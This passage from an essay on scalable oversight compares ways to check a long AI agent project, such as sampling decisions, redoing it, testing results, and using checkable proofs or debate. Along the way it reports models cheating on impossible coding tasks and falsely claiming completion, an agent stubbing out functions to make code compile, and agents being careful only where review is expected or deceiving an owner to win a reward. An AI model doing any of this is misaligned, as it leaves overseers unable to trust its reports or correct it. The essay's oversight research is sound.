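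This partly supports checking a few decisions thoroughly. With 100 hours, the hospital supervisor can spend three minutes on each of the 2,000 decisions or an hour on each of 100. But when learning the project takes 300 hours, even an hour may not be enough for her to find a subtle problem, because the time for each decision also has to cover learning the context, unless she has learned it some other way.

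Shlegeris also distinguishes having too few reviews from having them too late. If an overseer has to approve a potentially catastrophic action before it happens, the agent may sit idle while she investigates. A larger budget per action improves each judgment but lengthens the wait.

Christiano describes a related problem, informed oversight, that a larger budget doesn't automatically solve. To reward an agent properly, an overseer needs to know what the agent knew about the likely effects of its action, and being more intelligent than the agent doesn't guarantee this. For example, the hospital's agent may have noticed in the first month that the incomplete records came mostly from night admissions. A far better statistician who never saw those records could still approve the decision to drop them. Even an agent that isn't hiding anything may move on without writing such an observation down,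 so the log doesn't contain what the reviewer needs.

### One turn in a maze

A commenter on *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* raised a more basic objection. The commenter gave the example of an AI that turns left while solving a maze, and couldn't see what it would mean to understand that turn separately from the whole plan for getting through the maze. If long projects are like this, an overseer can't understand even one decision without understanding the whole plan.

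A reply in the thread answered with an example from software. An agent is told to fix a bug, writes some code, tests it and submits the change for review. The reviewer has to rate the change and check that it isn't harmful, such as by introducing a security weakness. To do that she needs to understand the relevant parts of the program, the tests the agent added and the purpose of the change, and she can consult the agent's full log if necessary. She can rate the fix without knowing the best possible one.

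Another reply suggested that a reviewer of the maze task could just check where the AI ends up, how long its path was and what resources it used, because nobody cares about the particular turns and they are unlikely to have harmful side effects. The reply added that a reviewer can make sense of an individual action only if the work is divided into steps, each with a specific goal, and that the reviewer may have to judge whether the AI divided it well.

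I think this is a good answer for software with clear requirements, where a step has a stated purpose and depends on a limited part of the program. It is weaker for the hospital. Dropping incomplete records achieves its stated purpose of cleaning the data, so asking how well the step did its job would not reveal the harm. The hospital also can't rely on the end result as a maze-solver can, because the forecast may look accurate for months before a bad night exposes the problem.

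A reviewer judging how well the agent handled one problem may also assume, without checking, that it handled a smaller problem inside it well. When the supervisor approves the choice of forecasting model in month five, she is judging only that the choice is sound if the data are. If her other 99 judgments make the same assumption, she has 100 favourable verdicts that all depend on data she never checked.

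### Sound parts and a wrong whole

Some projects go wrong even though every decision in them is defensible. For example, the hospital's agent might fill gaps in the emergency figures with the average of the neighbouring days, a common and reasonable method. Months later it might set the number of spare beds according to how much the figures vary from day to day, which is also reasonable. But the averages would have made the figures vary less, so the agent would provide too few spare beds. A reviewer who looked at either decision alone would approve it.

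A random sample of 100 out of 2,000 decisions has about a 1 in 400 chance of including both decisions in a particular pair. For a 95% chance of drawing both, she would need to check 1,950. But if she knows how the agent filled the gaps, she only needs to draw the later decision, so for pairs like this one, the combination problem is largely the context problem.

Small errors add up when they all lean the same way. Suppose that 200 of the agent's choices each lower the forecast by 0.1%, too little for a reviewer to object to. Together they lower it by about 18%. If the choices had leaned in random directions, they would mostly have cancelled out, leaving a typical error of about 1.4%. A supervisor who only marks each decision as right or wrong will miss the difference. But her sample would contain about ten of these choices, and if she also noted which way each one moved the forecast, finding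 that all ten lowered it would be a strong warning. This works only if she can tell the direction of effects too small to count as errors.

Drift can also weaken people's control over an AI system. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) describes how a system's authority can grow in small steps while people gradually lose sight of what it does, even though each step looks reasonable. The paper recommends that auditors examine whole sequences of actions to check whether the system's reach is expanding and whether the institution could still reconstruct and undo its work. An AI monitor could help, as long as it isn't examining its own behaviour.

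### Ten papers with one assumption

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute apply the combination argument to a project with very high stakes. They consider a plan to have AI agents do the research needed to make their successors safe. The project would end with an estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming themselves.

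In one example, agents write ten papers that each provide evidence that the next model isn't scheming. A reader who treats the papers as independent would conclude that the risk is low. But if all ten assume the same theory of how AI models behave, and that theory is wrong, all ten can be misleading.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose the chance that the model was scheming was 50% before the research, and each paper reports a test that a safe model always passes and a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes lower the risk to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case a scheming model passes every test. The risk after ten passes is then about 9%, and a hundred more tests of the same kind would hardly change it. A reviewer could read any of the papers thoroughly, find no mistake,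 and have no reason to suspect that the combined risk estimate was too low by a factor of about ninety.

Bowkis and colleagues say such correlations arise because the agents share training and data, human reviewers share biases, and the research uses common methods and assumptions. The dependence may show up only when three or more papers are considered together. Bowkis and colleagues also consider having an agent pick out a few key papers. This would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would have to trust the agent's judgment about which papers matter.

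### Errors that survive review

The same authors give four reasons why AI research may contain more errors that reviewers miss than human research does.

Training an agent on reviewers' verdicts discourages the errors they notice and leaves the others, so a clean sample can become weaker evidence. For example, a reviewer might recognise 90% of an agent's obvious errors and 10% of its subtle ones. If four-fifths of the errors are obvious, she recognises 74% of the errors she sees on average, so by the rule of three, 100 clean checks limit the error rate to about 4%. If training then removes all the obvious errors, the agent is better, but the reviewer recognises only 10% of those that remain. The same clean sample then limits the error rate only to about 30%.

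Agents may also make mistakes that don't resemble human ones. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that puts the word "scheming" in the name of a file used to test for scheming, which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. Future solutions may also rest on arguments that people can't follow, and spending more time on each decision won't help with those. Copies of one model share weights, data and training, so their outputs may be more closely correlated than those of different people, which makes it risky to count their agreement as confirmation.

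These are arguments about what is likely to happen, and the evidence for them is limited. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. So models do misreport difficult work, but they acknowledge that many current errors of this kind are relatively easy to catch. Their case is strongest for alignment research, where the only direct test of a safety estimate may be to deploy a dangerous system. In most fields, later work or experience exposes earlier mistakes. The hospital can compare its forecasts with the beds it used, although it may have to wait for a surge to check how well it predicts one.

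### Weighting the sample by importance

Defenders of sampling can reply that a supervisor who mainly wants to find a decisive error can concentrate on the decisions where an error would do the most harm, rather than sampling all decisions with equal probability. Nuclear inspectors do something similar. Lee and colleagues explain that the IAEA sorts items into groups and accepts a higher chance of missing a diversion at less sensitive kinds of facility.

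Suppose the supervisor marks 200 of the 2,000 decisions as important and gives them 80 of her 100 reviews. Each important decision then has a 40% chance of review, and each of the others about 1%. If her marking has a 50% chance of putting the decisive error in the important group, her overall chance of reviewing it is about 21%, roughly four times the 5% that a simple random sample gives her. Marking decisions at random would put the error in that group 10% of the time and leave her overall chance at 5%, so any marking that is better than random helps. She can still estimate the error rate by counting each error she finds in the important group as 2.5 errors and each one she finds elsewhere as 90, though the estimate will be noisier.

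The reply assumes that someone can recognise an important decision before reviewing it, which is a different skill from judging whether the decision was right. In the hospital's project, the decision that dropped the records would rank near the bottom by cost or novelty, but near the top by how many later decisions used its result. Ranking by later use would require a map of those dependencies. Sun and colleagues' results indicate that it is still uncertain whether AI monitors can reliably pick out such decisions. If the agent under review supplies the ranking, the supervisor is trusting the judgment she set out to check. If the agent can predict the ranking, it may learn to be careful only on the decisions she is likely to review, so even the least important decisions need some chance of review.

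Bowkis and colleagues suggest an alternative to selecting from the existing work, in which an agent would periodically condense a large body of research into a few new papers. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the condensed version alone, and the accuracy of its predictions would be the condensation's score. People would then have less to read and fewer results to combine. But because the score measures agreement with the original conclusions, a faithful summary would preserve any false assumption that all the original papers shared, and the reviewers would have to notice it there.

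### Reviewing the plan first

The supervisor could also review the agent's plan and correct it before the work begins. A plan is much shorter than a log, and it explains what each step is for. Reviewing it answers part of the maze objection, because she would judge the route before judging any of the turns. It also gives her some of the context she'll need when she later samples decisions.

This works only if the plan contains the choices that matter and the agent follows it, and neither is certain. The hospital's plan might include the step "clean the admissions data" but nothing about incomplete records, because the agent hadn't yet seen how many there were. The agent will probably revise the plan as it works, and those revisions are likely to include some of the most important decisions. The supervisor would need to see at least every substantial change, and someone or something would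 have to decide which changes were substantial.

### Keeping a reviewer on the project

The third reply is that although K is high, a reviewer who stays with the project needs to spend those hours only once. Three separate audits of the hospital's project, each by a newcomer, would take 930 hours, nearly as much as redoing the project. One reviewer who stayed with it could do all three in 330 hours and act on what she found while the work continued. Mitchell and colleagues favour supervision during the run for a different reason, arguing that reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch agents' errors and that nobody can list every possible sequence of actions for testing in advance.

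This arrangement requires a project slow enough for a person to follow. Over the six months of the hospital's human schedule, 300 hours of learning is about 12 hours a week. But Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days, or 264 hours, so nobody could have spent 300 hours learning that project while it ran. A hospital could make its agent pause for the reviewer, but it would lose some of the speed it hired the agent for. There is little experience to draw on, because most deployed agents still work in short stretches. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

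The reviewer also has to stay independent. If she accepted the decision to drop the records in month one, she will keep assuming it was right in everything she reviews afterwards, as the agent does. A newcomer might question it, but only after spending the 300 hours again. For 1,000 hours, the hospital could have a second team start from the raw records without seeing any of the first agent's choices.

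## The case for redoing the project or testing its result

People who favour redoing the project or testing its result think a supervisor should judge the project as a whole. To find out whether it can rely on the agent's forecast, the hospital can have a second team produce another from the raw records and compare the two, or it can compare the agent's forecast with the number of beds patients filled. The second team wouldn't have to learn what the agent did or judge any of its 2,000 decisions. Either check covers every decision at once, including combinations that go wrong although each decision looks fine on its own.

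### Redoing, rerunning and testing

Redoing the project means starting again from the same brief and raw data, without seeing the first run's choices. If people do it, it takes as much work as doing the whole project themselves. If an agent does it, it takes the computing for a second run plus the hours somebody spends comparing the results. A redo can expose any error that the second run doesn't repeat, including errors no reviewer would have recognised, because people can see a gap between two forecasts without knowing what caused it. But both runs start from the same brief and data, so an error in either can affect both. If the hospital asked for the number of beds in use at noon when it needed the number at midnight, two careful teams would both forecast the noon number.

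Rerunning is much cheaper. Someone runs the recorded steps again, with the same code on the same data, and looks at whether the same numbers come out. This exposes a result that depended on luck, or a figure in the agent's report that its code doesn't produce. It repeats every choice the agent made, so rerunning the hospital's code would drop the same incomplete records. (A supervisor can also rerun one step from a saved copy of the agent's working state and vary it.)

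Testing checks the finished product against something outside the project, such as measured outcomes, a list of required behaviours or a proof checker like Lean. Most of the work is in building the test, and repeating it takes little effort. A good test exposes any error that affects what it measures, wherever in the project the error arose.

But the test can repeat the project's mistakes. Suppose the supervisor withholds a year of patient records from the agent and later tests the forecast on them. If she first runs those records through the agent's cleaning code, the code will remove night admissions from them too, and the forecast will pass. She needs a count that doesn't depend on the agent's work, such as the ward staff's nightly tally of occupied beds.

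### Why a second run is not a gold standard

In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. This works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program, all from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar data and determines whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of another version they had tested heavily.

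Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 of the inputs at least two programs failed together, roughly ten times as many as if the failures had been independent, and on the worst inputs eight failed at once. Different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult inputs. On most of the inputs where any program failed, only one did, so a second version would usually have exposed the mistake, though less often than the engineers had calculated.

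Two runs can also disagree when neither contains a mistake. For *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams of researchers the same data on football players and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams' odds ratios, where 1 means no difference, ranged from 0.89 (slightly lower odds for dark-skinned players) to 2.93 (almost three times the odds). Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. The teams had made different but defensible choices about which statistical model to use and which other factors, such as a player's position, to adjust for. Neither the analysts' expertise nor their colleagues' ratings of the analyses explained much of the spread.

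So if a second forecast for the hospital came out 10% higher than the first, the supervisor couldn't conclude that either was wrong. She would have to learn a lot about both projects to find the choices behind the difference and decide which she preferred. She could easily miss a small surge problem among the harmless differences.

Agreement between the runs is hard to interpret too. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent handled the incomplete records wrongly. Assume that a second run makes the same choice nine times out of ten when the first choice was right, and one time in ten when it was wrong. If the two runs agree, the chance of an error falls to about 3%. If they differ, it rises to 69%. Now assume instead that the second run also repeats a wrong choice nine times out of ten. Then the chance of an error stays at 20% whether or not the runs agree, so she learns nothing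 about that decision from the second run.

That second assumption is realistic when the same model does both runs. As Bowkis and colleagues warned, copies of one model share weights and training data. If the model tends to drop incomplete records, a fresh copy will probably drop them too. A different model or a human team is a better choice, although different people can also share failures, as Knight and Leveson's students did.

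For these reasons, a redo is probably most useful for showing the supervisor which decisions to check. She can compare the two runs and read only the decisions where they differ. This gives her a short list without anyone having to guess which decisions are important, but it omits every mistake that both runs made.

### Judging an agent by its results

A reader who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can examine the book, or she can ask who wrote it and how they worked. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on automating alignment research, calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation, and notes that most real evaluations mix them. When people judge a colleague's research, for instance, they usually have good evidence that the colleague was trying to get it right. That evidence is harder to get for an AI system, so evaluators have to rely more on examining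 the output. When the output is hard to judge, process matters more, and evaluators need to know whether an agent that behaves well where people can check will also behave well where they can't.

In these terms, testing the forecast is output-focused and sampling the agent's decisions is largely process-focused. How well people can judge the work from its output alone depends on the field. Carlsmith is most optimistic where a single number measures success, and fairly optimistic about ordinary empirical science, where experiments and formal methods settle many disputes. He is most worried about conceptual work such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, where people mostly have to think about an argument and never get to see the answer.

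He also doubts that developers can easily train agents on long-run results, such as whether a business strategy makes money, because these results are few and take a long time to arrive.

A commenter thought the essay exaggerated the difficulty. The commenter argued that most bad work eventually becomes obvious. For example, a company with a poor head of marketing notices that it has no new customers. People also reached the moon without practising on earlier moon landings, so an agent that can pursue long-term goals may not need training on many long projects. It only needs to aim for the approval that comes at the end. The commenter imagined giving an agent $100,000 and promising a reward if it turned this into $1 billion. The owner would withdraw the money, then spend a year looking for crimes or other tricks before granting the reward. She wouldn't need to understand any of the agent's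 decisions.

This is the purest form of the case for judging results, and it explains how owners manage experts whose work they can't follow. But it depends on the agent being unable to deceive the owner or seize the reward, which the commenter conceded was rather implausible for a system able to make a billion dollars unaided. The commenter expected the arrangement to work for most of the economy until a catastrophe, and excluded cases like bridge design, where failure comes late and kills people.

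The hospital's project resembles the bridge in some ways. Suppose the surges that would expose the flaw in its forecast come at random, about four times a year. A one-month trial then has a 28% chance of including at least one, a three-month trial 63%, and a year-long trial 98%. If the hospital keeps its old staffing plan during the trial, a bad forecast does no harm, and the trial only delays the new plan. But if it has already closed a ward because of the forecast, it will discover the flaw only when a surge leaves patients without beds. Judging a project by its outcome works when someone can observe the outcome before depending on it, and three projects from 2026 show how much projects vary in this respect.

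### The Bun port: a test written before the work

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), its creator Jarred Sumner describes how Claude translated its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he is an interested party. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and the finished change added just over a million lines. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner thinks it would otherwise have taken three engineers a year.

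Nobody was going to read a million lines closely, so Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests. They were written in TypeScript, which was neither the old program's language nor the new one's, so the same tests could run on both. On one version of Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests containing about 1.39 million checks. Sumner merged the new code only after the whole suite passed on all six platforms, with no test deleted or skipped, and he confirmed by hand that the tests were really running.

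He also checked the process. Two further copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong. Sumner read the guide that told Claude how to translate, watched the output for signs of trouble, and compared a lot of the old and new code side by side, partly to check whether the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies. Checking the process caught a problem that would have looked like progress if he had measured only the output. When he asked for code that compiled, Claude began replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. The tests would presumably have exposed these later, but changing the reviewers' instructions stopped the problem within hours.

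By early July Sumner knew of 19 things that had worked in the old version and broke in the new one, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case a necessary step was inside a check that Rust leaves out of the version shipped to users, so the fault never appeared in the developers' own builds. In another, Claude had put in a placeholder value that cut the number of long file names the program could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects exceeded that. The lower limit also made it possible to reach an old off-by-one error that Claude had copied from the Zig code. A translation is a kind of redo with the original in view, and here both versions contained the same mistake, which went unnoticed until an unrelated change exposed it.

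For a change of this size, 19 known regressions in about eight weeks is a good record, and the new version also fixed 128 bugs. According to Sumner, Anthropic's Claude Code has run on it since June and hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026), a programmer, inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found evidence that it contains the new Bun. But the port was close to an ideal case for testing. The old program defined the right behaviour in almost every situation, people had written the tests over years for other reasons, and the team could repair a fault in days. The hospital, by contrast, has no earlier forecasting system that it wants to reproduce exactly.

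### OpenAI's manuscripts: proofs with and without a checker

A Lean proof is a stricter test than any collection of examples, because Lean checks every step. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by a model it hadn't released. They belong to 372 families of related results, and about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). For the others, readers had to rely on ordinary mathematical argument.

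OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI revised 14 others. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI said it had found the problems in an internal audit, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician quoted by Infobae, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he expects some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

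A spot check would have been a poor way to find the sign error. A random sample of 30 of the 722 manuscripts would have had a 12% chance of including any of the three. If the sample had included one of the two dependent papers, the reader would also have had to trace its construction back to the source. Lean automatically rejects a sign error that breaks an argument, provided that the Lean proof follows the written one.

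That proviso has already mattered for the Lean proof that OpenAI published in September with its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a valid but different solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two proofs. So a proof can pass Lean's check while the argument in the paper, which people will read and cite, remains unchecked.

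Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. This matters because the same model often writes both the original argument and the Lean version. For an earlier set of results, described in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model that found the arguments also translated each into Lean. Lean will reject an invalid step even if the model repeats it, which a second run of the model couldn't guarantee. But if the model misstates the theorem, Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. A person therefore still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, though these are usually far shorter than the proof.

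Checking the proofs can't answer every question about the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of them in his own field, number theory, and thought only seven were of interest, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Only one had a formal check. OpenAI also said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to a single agent, a claim about process that even a perfect proof wouldn't support. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises people to treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work.

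The number of attempts also matters for unchecked results, but not for those with a sound Lean proof. OpenAI posed the model about 4,000 problems and published what it judged significant. Without a check, choosing the most convincing arguments from thousands of attempts also selects convincing mistakes. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

### Unpublished research questions, judged by the people who had answered them

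In most research, the closest thing to a test of the finished product is an expert's opinion, which can be unreliable. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and rerunning the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite those figures as a reason for using better-informed judges. They took the central question from each of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in tables has shifted away from what a model was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days,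 with $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded its write-ups. They had spent months on the same question, so they had context that an outside reviewer would need hundreds of hours to acquire.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired broken machines and supplied a single script that reproduced every result. Rerunning their work would have revealed few problems. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. They objected mainly to the agents' choices: the agents had tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and drawn conclusions that didn't follow. In the study of shifted data, the agent tried several signals that failed, then argued that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this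 "a huge leap".

The experiment also included something close to a redo. Kirgis and colleagues gave the question about shifted data to a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in different software. It found and used a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But GPT-5.6 Sol also ran experiments that were too small and reported a negative finding. A supervisor who had only the two AI papers might well have taken the broadly similar negative results from two rival companies' models as confirmation.

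AI reviewers of the finished papers did better than one might expect. In about fifteen rounds, the agent's own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, and it made many of the same criticisms as the experts. But it listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the tool would have recommended accepting a good one.

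Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also planned further runs with stronger models, which may score higher. The more durable finding is that rerunning the code, comparing two models and asking an expert led to different conclusions about the same work. Only the expert identified the bad choice of data as the reason to reject it. Expert review also took the most time, at several days per paper from people who had in effect already done the project.

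### Redo, test or sample at the hospital

The table compares the options for the hospital's forecast, using invented but plausible figures. A separate human team has a 50% chance of also dropping the incomplete records, while a second run of the same model has a 90% chance. Comparing two forecasts takes 50 hours, and someone then traces any important difference to its cause. Testing takes 40 hours, and the surges come four times a year.

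| Check | People's time | Chance of exposing the dropped records |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling 100 decisions | 310 hours, mostly learning the project | 2.5%, or about 28% if later decisions carry traces of the error |
| Redoing with the same model | 50 hours | 10% |
| Redoing with a separate human team | 1,050 hours | 50% |
| Testing against a year of nightly bed counts | 40 hours, plus up to a year's wait | 98% |

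Testing the result is clearly better here, because the hospital already measures what it cares about. The test would also detect the combined effect of the 200 small choices that lower the forecast by 18%. The supervisor can run it without waiting for new bed counts if she sets aside a year of existing ones before the project starts and the agent never sees them.

She does have to choose the right measure. Suppose the forecast falls 40 beds short on each of four nights in the year and is otherwise no worse than a sound one. Averaged over 365 nights, that adds less than half a bed to the typical error, so the forecast would pass a test that scored only the average. She has to check the worst nights separately, and to know to do that she must have thought about surges beforehand. A reviewer who reads decisions needs similar knowledge but might learn it from the log.

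She also can't tell from a good score whether the method is sound. Like the agent that used one fly to represent the whole group, the forecasting system could be right for reasons that won't hold next year, for instance because a neighbouring hospital happened to be taking the overflow. Bed counts also don't show whether the agent copied patient records somewhere it shouldn't have, though a sample of its actions might if it did so often enough.

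The supervisor can test the bed forecast first, then read the decisions related to any problems the test reveals. If the forecast is inaccurate on winter nights, she can start with the decisions about night admissions rather than a random sample. If the hospital had asked for a plan for the next pandemic, the outcome might not be known for decades, and she would have to rely on redoing the project or reading its decisions.

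## The case for arranging work so that local checks suffice

In the hospital's log, a decisive error may be just one entry out of 2,000, and the other entries may give no hint of it to a reader who doesn't know the project. People who favour restructuring the work think the problem lies in how the work is recorded. If the agent had to present its work in a form designed for checking, the supervisor might learn a lot from a small part of it. Such forms exist for some kinds of work, and the theory behind them makes it fairly clear which kinds.

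### Testing a matrix product

The simplest example is a test that the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. It checks a claimed product of two matrices (here, square tables of numbers) without repeating the multiplication. Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 5). Their product has the rows (4, 10) and (10, 20), but an agent reports a matrix C with the rows (4, 10) and (10, 21), so one of its four entries is wrong.

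A reviewer who recomputed one entry at random would find the mistake a quarter of the time. In Freivalds's test, she tosses a coin for each column of C, which gives her a random list r of zeros and ones. She multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is right, the two always agree. With the wrong C, the four possible lists give these results:

| r | B times r | A times that | C times r | Do they agree? |
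|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Yes |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Yes |
| (0, 1) | (0, 5) | (10, 20) | (10, 21) | No |
| (1, 1) | (2, 6) | (14, 30) | (14, 31) | No |

Two of the four lists expose the mistake, so each test has a one in two chance of catching it. The chance is at least one in two for matrices of any size with any number of wrong entries. To see why, pick one wrong entry and suppose the coin for its column is tossed last. That toss decides whether the entry's error is included in its row's total. If the other errors in the row cancel out, including this one makes the total wrong, and if they don't, leaving it out keeps the total wrong. So at least one of the two outcomes of the last toss reveals a problem.

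The saving is large for big matrices. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. One test takes three million, so 20 tests take 60 million, or 6% of the original work. A wrong product has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing all 20. With the same 60 million multiplications, the reviewer could instead recompute 60,000 of the million entries in C, but if only one entry were wrong, she would have a 6% chance of finding it.

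Freivalds's test does so much better because every entry in C can affect its outcome. This is possible because an exact equation, AB = C, connects the answer to the inputs. If the hospital's forecasting system multiplies large matrices, the test could check that arithmetic with little computation. But if the agent had built the forecast from data without the night admissions, the test would not detect the omission, because it checks only the multiplication.

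### Proofs that a reader can check in a few places

Computer scientists have a far more general result, the PCP (probabilistically checkable proofs) theorem. As Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) summarise it in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, if a computer can check a solution in a reasonable time, the solution can be rewritten so that reading just three randomly chosen bits is a meaningful check. Three bits won't catch every false solution, but repeating the check soon makes a mistake very unlikely to go undetected.

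The rewriting works by spreading any error over the whole text. For example, a toy code can encode the message 101 by going through every group of its three positions and writing 0 if the group contains an even number of ones and 1 if it contains an odd number. There are eight groups, including the empty one, and the result is 01011010. The message 100, which differs in one bit, becomes 01001101. The two codes differ in four of their eight places, so a reader who checks one place at random can tell them apart half the time. This would still be true if the messages were 1,000 bits long and differed in one bit. Each place in the code corresponds to one set of coin tosses in Freivalds's test, so the writer has in effect answered every possible random test in advance.

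The reader also has to check that the text is a genuine code and not just a set of convenient bits. She can do this with three reads. For example, the bits for position 1 and position 3 must together determine the bit for the two as a group. Changing many bits breaks many of these rules, and if the writer changes only a few, the rest of the code still encodes the original message.

A real probabilistically checkable proof combines such a code with the rules that each step must follow, so that a single invalid step makes a fixed share of all possible checks fail. The toy code would be far too long for a real proof, because each extra bit doubles its length, but the codes used to prove the theorem are much shorter.

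A project log lacks this property because an error in it changes only one entry and the later work that depends on it. The agent could encode its log, but that would help only if an exact rule determined whether each entry was valid. Lean provides such a rule for proofs, but nobody has one for when it is acceptable to drop incomplete patient records.

Defining a valid step instead as one that a careful reviewer would approve makes the check depend on a black box, a source of answers whose workings nobody can write down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the PCP theorem is false for computations that consult a black box. In the hospital project, if the agent wrongly claims that a careful reviewer would approve of dropping the records, it can encode a record of its work that is fully consistent with this claim. Only asking a reviewer about that step would expose the error, and the encoding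 doesn't help the supervisor choose that question from among 2,000.

### Work that can tolerate a few wrong answers

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives a way around this for some kinds of work. The paper studies interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted system (here, the AI) answers questions from a much weaker verifier. It cites other researchers' proof that no such method works for every computation that uses a black box. Such methods fail when the result depends on every one of the black box's answers, because the verifier then has to check them all.

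Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the result stays the same if up to a share ε (epsilon) of the answers are wrong, and they call such a computation robust. In the version of their method that uses the fewest human answers, the verifier needs a number proportional to 1/ε, however long the computation is. Suppose the hospital's forecast would stay the same with up to 100 wrong judgments out of 2,000. If the forecast is wrong, more than 100 judgments must be wrong, and 58 random checks have at least a 95% chance of including one of them.

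The method also handles questions that depend on earlier answers, as an agent's decisions do. At the start, the AI sends a checksum (a short string calculated from a longer text) for its list of questions and answers at each level of dependence. This stops it from changing its answers later to suit the entries the verifier picks. The verifier then picks entries, and a person checks whether the answers are right. The AI must also prove that these were the correct questions to ask, given the earlier answers, which leads to checks at the level below, and so on down to the original input. In the version that works even against a dishonest AI with unlimited computing power, the number of human answers grows roughly in proportion to the number of levels.

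Facts are easier to check than judgments. If the AI consults a database encoded as a low-degree polynomial, a single query is enough for the check. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree almost everywhere, so this encoding spreads errors, as the toy code does. The hospital's patient records could in principle be encoded this way, but human opinions about how to use them have no such structure.

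Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement. People make mistakes, so a result that changes whenever a few of their answers change isn't worth much. They suggest creating robustness through redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. But some projects are unavoidably fragile, because a single error can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention companies and governments that lost millions because of misplaced commas in contracts and laws.

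To tolerate some errors, the hospital could have five agents, each based on a different model, clean the data separately, and then use the median of their forecasts. If two of them dropped the incomplete records, the median would probably still be sound.

### Letting an opponent choose what to check

A second AI might be able to point to an error that a random sample would probably miss. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018 and called it debate. Two AI systems argue about a claim, narrowing their disagreement until a person can settle it.

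*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI submits a large change to a program, and another looks for faults. The critic claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a certain input, and the first AI defends the function by tracing it step by step. The critic then objects to a single step, which relies on a library of existing code, and the first AI cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the working system uses a different version from the one documented. A person can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the change.

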